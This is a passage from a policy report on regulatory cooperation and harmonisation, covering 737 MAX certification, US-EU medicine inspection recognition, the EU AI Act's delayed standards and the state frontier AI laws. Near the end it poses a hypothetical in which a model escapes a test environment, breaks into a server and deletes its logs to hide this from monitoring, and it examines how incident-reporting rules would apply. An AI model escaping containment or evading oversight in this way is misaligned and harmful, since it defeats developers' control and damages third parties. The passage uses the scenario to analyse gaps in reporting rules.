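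The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA get involved earlier, hire more experienced engineers and protect Boeing employees who raise concerns. It also recommended that authorities revise their shared rule on modified aircraft, which lets manufacturers certify some unchanged parts of an old design to older standards. Under this rule, the MAX had not needed a modern central alerting system. The reviewers thought the rule dealt well enough with single changes but poorly with the combined effect of many.

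In December 2020, Congress passed a law barring the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has itself reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law gives foreign regulators a better reason to trust the FAA's findings, since a wrong assumption of this kind contributed to both 737 MAX crashes.

### The first medicines agreement fails

Medicine factories have to follow rules on good manufacturing practice, which cover things such as cleanliness, record-keeping and testing. European and US regulators used to inspect a factory in Ireland separately if it sold to both markets, sometimes in the same year, even if it had a strong record.

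In 1988, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Commission began discussing how to rely on each other's inspections of drug manufacturing. They finished negotiating in June 1997 and signed an agreement in London on 18 May 1998, according to FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998). Each side would normally accept the other's inspection reports, but only from authorities whose regulatory systems it had judged equivalent to its own. The agreement allowed three years for these judgements.

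Some commenters on the FDA's plans feared that trade officials had put the deal before patients' interests. The FDA replied that it had led the talks on medicines and that it alone would decide which authorities were equivalent. It had an agreement with the US Trade Representative's office to guarantee this. It had also insisted on the three-year assessment, which was missing from early drafts.

But neither side ever fully implemented the medicines part of the agreement. Lack of money was probably one reason, as the FDA had no extra funding for the assessments and said it would carry them out as its resources permitted. *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, an article on a trade site, attributes this to differences between the two legal systems. Equivalence of whole systems was a demanding test because EU countries apply common rules through their own national authorities.

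Congress removed some of the legal obstacles in 2012. A new law let the FDA recognise a foreign authority's inspections if it found that authority capable of meeting American requirements, as FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* explains. The law also let the FDA share certain trade secrets with foreign governments without asking the company first. Inspection reports are full of trade secrets, so an agreement to exchange them would be of little use without this permission.

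### What the FDA examined

In 2014, the FDA started sending experts to watch the EU audit its own national inspectorates. In 2017, the two sides agreed a new version of the medicines annex, in which the test was whether each authority was "capable". The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) stresses that a capable authority does not need procedures identical to the FDA's, but it must have the legal power to inspect, enough resources, trained inspectors, ways to manage conflicts of interest and the means to act against dangerous products.

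The FDA assessed each country in two stages. First, FDA staff observed an EU audit, which used 78 indicators based on an international scheme for inspectorates. During the audit, they watched the country's inspectors at work in a factory. The FDA then did its own review of the country's laws, conflict-of-interest policies, training records, list of factories and sample inspection reports. Before exchanging trade secrets, the FDA also had to certify that the country's government could protect them and get its written commitment to do so.

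The EU had to assess only one American authority. It confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA had the "capability, capacity and procedures" to inspect at a level equivalent to its own, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), a document from the European Medicines Agency. (The FDA says the assessment formally ended in July.)

The arrangement began on 1 November 2017 with only some EU countries, and the FDA added others as it finished assessing them. The agreement could be terminated if any country was still unrecognised on 15 July 2019, although some extensions were possible, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*. The FDA recognised Germany on 26 June. According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, it recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28 members at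 the time, on 11 July, and the assessments took five years.

The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a list of recognised authorities, dates Estonia's recognition to November 2019, four months after the process ended. This must be a misprint, since the EMA gives the date as November 2018.

The same list shows that some recognitions are narrow. Slovakia's covers only factories that make a single chemically synthesised ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. Malta's excludes sterile and biological medicines. Partial recognition lets a regulator accept the work an authority does well and keep inspecting the rest, but it also means that the total of "all 28 countries" can suggest broader recognition than exists.

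### Inspections avoided

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that in the first two years the FDA deferred 157 inspections in the EU, about six a month, after reviewing information from European authorities. The FDA had not yet recognised every country at that time. The EU also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 for the EU.

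The figures do not show whether medicines became safer, or whether the savings outweighed the work of five years of assessments. Abdoo, an FDA official, acknowledged that more data was needed. A committee of the US National Academies had looked at similar agreements around the world and found surprisingly little evidence of how well they worked.

Since 11 July 2019, companies importing American medicines into the EU have also been spared retesting each batch if the manufacturer tested it in the United States. This exemption began only once the United States had recognised every EU country's inspections.

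The FDA has continued to use inspection reports from trusted foreign regulators in place of some of its own visits, according to the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. The FDA has also been losing inspectors faster than it can hire them. This shortage makes the foreign reports valuable, but an agency short of inspectors may also find them harder to refuse.

### Extensions up to 2026

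The EU and US extended their mutual recognition agreement on inspections to veterinary medicines on 11 May 2023, according to EMA's *Progress with EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections for veterinary medicines*. The FDA recognised 16 countries within weeks. The trade article *MRA* gave July 2024 as the first target for finishing the rest. The two sides later moved the target to 31 January 2025, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA updated Q&As on the impact of the EU-US MRA*. The FDA completed the last assessments on 29 May 2026.

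Since 1 October 2025, following a pilot programme, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, for example in India. They decide case by case whether to do so, and can postpone an inspection that they would otherwise need before approving a medicine.

In June 2026, nearly nine years after it began, the working arrangement still did not cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma. The United States has separate agreements with Switzerland and with the United Kingdom, which needed its own after leaving the EU.

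### Trust in an inspectorate and trust in a design

The regulators wanted to see different things before relying on each other:

| Decision | What the regulator needed to see |
|---|---|
| FDA relies on an EU country's factory inspections | An audit of the inspectorate, its laws, staff and sample reports, and protection for trade secrets |
| EU relies on the FDA's inspections | Capability, capacity and procedures equivalent to its own |
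| EASA validates the original 737 MAX | FAA certification, plus its own review of selected subjects |
| EASA lets the 737 MAX return | An explanation of the accidents, approved changes, its own wider design review and trained crews |

The FDA spent years examining foreign drug-factory inspectorates, and it can still request their report on a particular factory and question them about it. It relies on their factual findings but decides for itself how to act on them, and it keeps the right to inspect any factory. If it loses confidence in one inspectorate, it can resume its own inspections in that country while the agreement continues elsewhere.

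EASA relied on the FAA's conclusion that large parts of an aircraft met the rules. It could stop relying on that conclusion for the 737 MAX in a day, since grounding an aircraft requires only serious doubt. Reaching its own conclusion took much longer, because EASA first had to learn the workings of a flight control system it had already approved.

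## The EU AI Act: legal duties that arrived before the standards

In the cases so far, national regulators mostly had an international text to copy, but copied it late. The European Union's AI Act instead entered into force, on 1 August 2024, before anyone had finished the technical standards meant to explain how to comply with it. The standards were so late that the EU postponed many of the Act's duties. The law postponing them took effect six days before the first of those duties were due to start.

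The postponed duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have separate duties, which the EU did not postpone, and can follow a voluntary code in place of standards. The high-risk rules still matter to frontier developers because other companies build high-risk products on their models, and because the Act provides for the same kind of standards for the models themselves.

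### How EU product law uses standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. For example, the law on machines might require that moving parts do not injure the operator, and a standard would then specify how narrow a gap must be to keep fingers out.

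The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, and they can refuse. If they accept, their experts draft it, and national members comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Such a standard is called a harmonised standard. A product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so an authority that disagrees has to prove its case, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

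A harmonised standard stays voluntary, unlike a standard that American law incorporates by reference. A manufacturer can show compliance in some other way, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and has to persuade the authority that it complies, so most companies prefer the standard.

Article 40 of the AI Act gives the same presumption to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose models (Future of Life Institute, *Article 40*). The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate to an "appropriate" level, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants needs to know how to measure the software's errors, whose applications to test it on, and how many errors are too many. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract, which makes them hard for companies to apply without standards.

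### Missed deadlines and one finished standard

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing the standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first asked them for standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025.

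In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and the following April they said the work would run into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless replaced the earlier request with one that set a deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later. It also gave the two organisations two months to update their work plan, so the plan could arrive a week before the work was due. The deadline may have looked realistic when officials began drafting the request, but by June nobody involved can have expected to meet it.

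The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission called these subjects technically complex and novel. The drafters had also started from the proposed law and had to adjust to the final version. The standards must reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which is unfamiliar work for a standards committee. Engineers can use heating tests to agree on a temperature limit for a battery, but they have no similar test for how much unfairness to allow in a hiring tool.

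In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up work on AI standards. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. The organisations can now publish an AI standard without the vote if the enquiry is positive. They will address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves months, but a company could spend money complying with the first version while the committee is already correcting it.

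The records for the main drafts show how far they have slipped:

| Standard | Enquiry due | Enquiry reached | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Planned for 30 May 2027 |
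| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Not known | May 2026 | Not known |

The first three rows come from iTeh Standards' catalogue pages for *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, and the last comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The logging draft reached its enquiry more than 15 months late. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before that draft's planned publication date, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue another.

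Only the quality management standard is finished. It does not seem to have used the shortcut, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, 11 months after the second deadline. Its citation in the Official Journal takes effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That date is ten weeks after the first high-risk duties were originally due to start.

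CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it announced that EN 18286 "changes everything". The standard covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible for what, which records to keep and how to control changes over a system's life. It does not specify, for example, how accurate hiring software has to be.

There is also legal doubt about whether Article 40's presumption of conformity covers quality management systems. The article grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, but the duty to have a quality management system comes from Article 17, in Section 3. A passage that the EU added to Article 40 in July 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers seem to think it covers quality management, though a strict reader could still disagree.

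Some critics object to how the committee works as well as its pace. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the affiliations, which makes the accusation hard to prove or refute. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission stressed its safeguards: seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and it checks every standard before citing it.

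Consumers had at least some say in EN 18286. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed from the beginning and supports the result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

### Why the EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC had already published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets Europe adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on them where it can.

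It decided against doing so here because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. BSI (2026), the British standards body, made a similar comparison for its customers. Article 17 requires a provider to have a strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment. BSI found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 or in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, that meets this requirement.

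The EU had a fairly good reason not to cite ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. The standard has to suit organisations under any country's law, so it leaves them a lot of freedom to choose their own objectives. If the EU had cited it as it was, a company could have gained a legal presumption of compliance without dealing with duties that exist only in the Act, such as reporting serious incidents to European authorities.

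A less drastic option was to adopt the international text with a European supplement. The Commission's request allows standards based partly on ISO or IEC work, but only if they are consistent with the Act's definitions and objectives and with "Union values and principles". This option might not have worked for quality management, because a supplement can fill a gap more easily than it can replace a definition used throughout a document. It may work better for narrow technical subjects such as logging.

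The extra work falls on companies that sell in several markets. A developer in Singapore with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to recheck its procedures against a second document before it can claim the presumption of conformity under EU law. If anyone complained to the WTO, the EU would presumably rely on the exception for inappropriate international standards.

### The Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties

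*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it delayed them by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

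The law's preamble gives the late standards as a main reason. Without them, a company has to guess what the requirements mean, pay to meet that guess, and perhaps pay again if the standard turns out differently. Many countries had also been late in setting up enforcement authorities and arrangements for independent assessment. Without a shared standard or guidance, authorities in 27 countries might have interpreted the same article differently, which would have defeated much of the purpose of having one law. These arguments are strongest for small companies, which can't afford a team of lawyers to interpret terms such as "appropriate".

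Opponents of the delay can reply that harmonised standards are voluntary, so the duties never depended on them, and that companies had been able to read the requirements since 2024. Meanwhile, job applicants rejected by a faulty system go without the Act's high-risk protections for 16 more months. The delay also rewards slowness, because companies that will have to obey the rules send experts to the committee that writes the standards, and they have now seen that late standards can postpone their duties. This doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose, and the subject is hard enough to explain a long delay by itself.

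If standards are late, the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give a similar presumption of conformity. The preamble lists the late arrival of these specifications among the reasons for postponing, so the EU partly excused the delay by citing work the Commission could have done. Writing them would also have taken time and expertise, but the Commission had known about significant delays since September 2024.

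The EU could not easily have used enforcement discretion for high-risk systems, as PHMSA does for its late rules, because national authorities do most of the enforcement and a promise by the European Commission not to enforce would not bind them all. People can also sue or complain on the basis of a duty that is formally in force, even if a regulator has promised not to enforce it.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for much longer than 16 months. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without extra certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.) Companies therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and to avoid significant changes later, possibly including changes that would make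 the systems safer. Software usually needs updating, so fewer companies may benefit than the wording suggests, but much depends on what counts as "significant".

The new dates leave little room for further delay. EN 18286 took about 11 weeks to go from its announcement to the date its citation takes effect. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027 as planned and the Commission takes equally long, the presumption will be available in mid-August. Companies would then have about three and a half months to adapt before the duties start, provided the committee keeps to its schedule, which it hasn't done so far.

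In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the member states instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Lawmakers have postponed the duties once and might do so again, but fixed dates still weaken the incentive to delay standards, because another late standard will not move the duties without a new vote.

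The same law brings some equivalence into the AI Act. Where an EU product law already protects health, safety or rights at least as well as the Act does, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited for the products concerned, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This applies only to other EU laws, so a company cannot comply with an American or British rule instead.

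### A code in place of standards for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

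There is no harmonised standard for these duties. Article 40 allows for one, but the Commission's request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems. Until a standard exists, the Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the autumn of 2024, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and published it on 10 July 2025. This was ten weeks after the Act's deadline, but the Code still took far less time than EN 18286, which came more than three years after the Commission's first request. The experts could decide on a text after hearing objections, whereas a standards committee needs its national members to agree.

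The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. A signatory writes a safety framework, evaluates each model against it and sends the Commission's AI Office a report before releasing the model. The signatory is normally supposed to have outside evaluators test the model too, but can skip this if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents and requirements for protecting model weights.

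The Code standardises developers' procedures more than their risk thresholds. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, though the AI Office can question those choices. Two companies can therefore follow the same chapter and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. A regulator of radioactive packages, by contrast, can look up how much a cask may leak after the fire test. No comparable limit exists for how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, and the experts had little chance of developing one in ten months.

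By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several smaller companies had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties as those that did, but they must show in their own way how they meet them. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would. According to the Omnibus preamble, the codes have limited legal effect and do not give a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve this kind of code by a formal legal act, which could have given it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

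### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties on general-purpose models carried no penalties. The Commission, which alone enforces them, received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

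The Commission had promised that if signatories did not fully carry out their commitments in the first year, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them to comply. Unlike PHMSA with its notices, the Commission gave up very little by promising this, because it could not yet fine anyone.

No provider of a general-purpose model seems to have faced a fine, recall or formal proceeding by early October 2026. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because two months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case and requests for documents need not be public.

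In July, the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's supervision to cover most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as chatbots, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. This avoids 27 investigations of the same chatbot, but it also makes the quality of enforcement depend heavily on one office. Lawmakers seem to have worried about this, because they required in the Act that the office have adequate resources, though they didn't specify an amount.

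### What the Act allows for testers outside the EU

Some high-risk systems need an independent assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to do this. The European Commission's *Article 39* also allows organisations outside the EU to carry out these assessments if the EU has an agreement with their country. They must meet the same requirements as European bodies, on matters such as independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

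This is mutual recognition like that in the EU's agreement with Canada. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links it to the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement and supports recognising competent assessors wherever they are based.

The EU does not seem to have concluded any such agreement for the AI Act. Its existing agreements on conformity assessment work sector by sector, so the parties would have to add AI to them or negotiate new ones. They have had little reason to hurry, since the high-risk duties have not started and the standards that a foreign laboratory would test against are mostly unfinished. The FDA and the EU took 21 years to finish recognising each other's inspectors, even with a signed agreement and well-established rules on medicine factories.

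Even a generous agreement under Article 39 would do little for frontier models. Providers can assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, with biometric systems the main exception, and general-purpose models do not go through notified bodies. If a government institute in London or Washington tests a new model for dangerous abilities, the developer can include the results in its report to the AI Office, but Article 39 does not require the office to accept them.

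## Frontier AI laws in the United States: several rulebooks for the same developer

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Office. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which apply to the same few companies. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, often word for word, and so harmonised their rules with California's without an international body or a formal agreement. The three laws still differ in their deadlines, paperwork and audits, and no state accepts a report filed with another.

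### Three laws from one text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of these laws, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

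New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment brought the law closer to California's, which could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. The original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York has since lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

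Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a model can trigger the EU's strictest duties but none under these state laws. Most of the state duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

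A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers capability thresholds, safeguards, the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer reviews it every year and has 30 days to publish and justify any important change. When it releases a new model, it publishes a report summarising its risk assessments. It also sends the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

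The laws focus on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, as under the EU Code of Practice.

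The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
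| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are small for large developers. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones can be penalised for failing to do so.

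Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, and examines the company's internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test a model, although Morrison Foerster describes the audits as safety audits of frontier models. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The company then publishes the report with redactions. An audit like this can show that a company skipped an evaluation it had promised to run, but it might not show that an evaluation the company did run was a bad one.

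Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the override of local AI rules as a distinctive feature of the Illinois law. California's law has a narrower override, which blocks city and county laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The three states' laws could easily diverge, because no committee maintains their common text the way the UN experts in Geneva maintain the Model Regulations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's regulator starts making its own yearly recommendations in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements by regulation. If California raises its computing threshold, the other two states are not obliged to raise theirs.

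### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with AI auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the companies they assess pay them, as long as the payment terms don't depend on the result.

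No developer has to hire an organisation that California has designated. A developer might do so anyway because, if someone sues over harm caused by its model, a court can treat an audit that followed one of the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Illinois may create more demand, because a developer that needs a yearly audit there could presumably choose a California-designated organisation that also meets the Illinois rules.

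California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

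### Where the laws defer to other rules

All three laws refer to outside standards without naming any. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This is much weaker than incorporation by reference, because a developer could probably comply by explaining which standards it has considered and why it follows few of them.

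The clause becomes stronger once a developer commits to a standard. If a large developer's framework says it follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, the developer has to follow it, because all three states can penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The developer can drop the standard later if it publishes the change and a justification.

The laws also contain a form of equivalence for federal rules. A state regulator can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer then tells the state that it intends to comply by following the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it has also broken state law. The details differ:

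| | Must the state designate a suitable rule? | What federal compliance replaces | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, it may | Incident reporting | None |
| New York | No, it may | Incident reporting | The developer sends the state a copy of each federal report |
| Illinois | Yes | The whole act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal rule | The federal rule must require equivalent outside audits |

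Because these clauses cover guidance documents, they could make voluntary federal advice enforceable. For example, a federal agency might issue guidance in which it asks developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours. The agency could not fine a company that ignored the guidance. But if California designated it and a large developer chose to rely on it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty for a late report.

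None of the three laws names a federal rule, and there is probably no suitable one to designate yet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, describes the states as acting without a federal AI framework. The voluntary federal arrangements made since then do not seem to include incident-reporting rules like the states'. Illinois's agency will therefore probably have no suitable rule to designate at the start of 2027, when it will have a duty to do so.

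Only American federal rules qualify, so a state cannot use these clauses to accept a report made under the EU Code or an international standard. California's yearly review of its definitions is a little more open to international standards, because the Department of Technology must consider their thresholds. The department must also align its recommendations with a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's purposes, but only the legislature can change the law.

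SB 813 has the broadest clause, which requires California's agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and let organisations reuse audits made for "substantially similar requirements". The clause isn't limited to federal requirements, so an Illinois audit could qualify, and perhaps a European one. This is the closest any of these laws comes to mutual recognition. The clause will save little work at first, because SB 813 does not require developers to have audits.

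### One break-in and four reporting systems

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in a closed environment. The model finds a way onto the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion.

The developer might not have to report this to any of the three states. They share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

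- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first and third parts require death or injury. The second probably doesn't apply either, because the break-in caused far less harm than the definition of catastrophic risk requires. That leaves deception, and if the model broke in openly and the developer's monitoring recorded every step, the developer could reasonably conclude that no state requires a report.

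If the model also deleted its activity logs to hide the break-in, the fourth part would probably apply, but there is an exception for evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". The developer designed its test to elicit hacking, and might argue that evading the monitoring was part of the same test. A regulator could answer that nobody had asked the model to deceive the people running the test. The statutes don't specify how broadly to read "this behavior", and two states could easily read it differently.

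The high threshold spares regulators from reading about every minor malfunction, but it also excludes break-ins that hurt nobody. These can still be useful warnings, because other developers may have the same weakness in their test environments. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, including this gap, so an incident that falls outside one state's definition will probably fall outside all three.

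The EU Code of Practice covers more because it builds on the AI Act's term "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure as well as death and injury. Its deadlines vary by incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The break-in would probably count as a cybersecurity breach whether or not the model hid it. The developer could argue that the AI Act does not yet apply to a model it has not released in the EU. The state laws avoid this problem by explicitly covering internal use.

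If the model deleted its logs and the EU rules apply, the developer has these duties:

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deception showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| New York | Same | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Same |
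| Illinois | Same | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that it occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | Same |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days after learning of the model's involvement | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | What happened, the harm, the model's role and the developer's response, with later updates |

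If the developer works out what happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, its EU report on Saturday, and its California report on Tuesday 16 March. If the server belonged to a hospital and the break-in put patients in immediate danger, all three states would also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

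The developer could use one document for every recipient if it wrote the document with the detail Europe expects and finished it by Thursday morning. It would still have to send the document to each recipient separately and explain why the incident qualifies under two different definitions. With a designated federal rule, one federal report could replace those to California and Illinois, and New York would get a copy. The EU would still need its own report. If the model had not hidden the break-in, the developer might have to report it only to the EU.

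Regulators could reduce this duplication by sharing reports. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", which might include the EU's AI Office. The California and Illinois laws list the state's own legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients, so neither state has clear permission to send a report to the AI Office.

### Voluntary federal promises and the dispute over state laws

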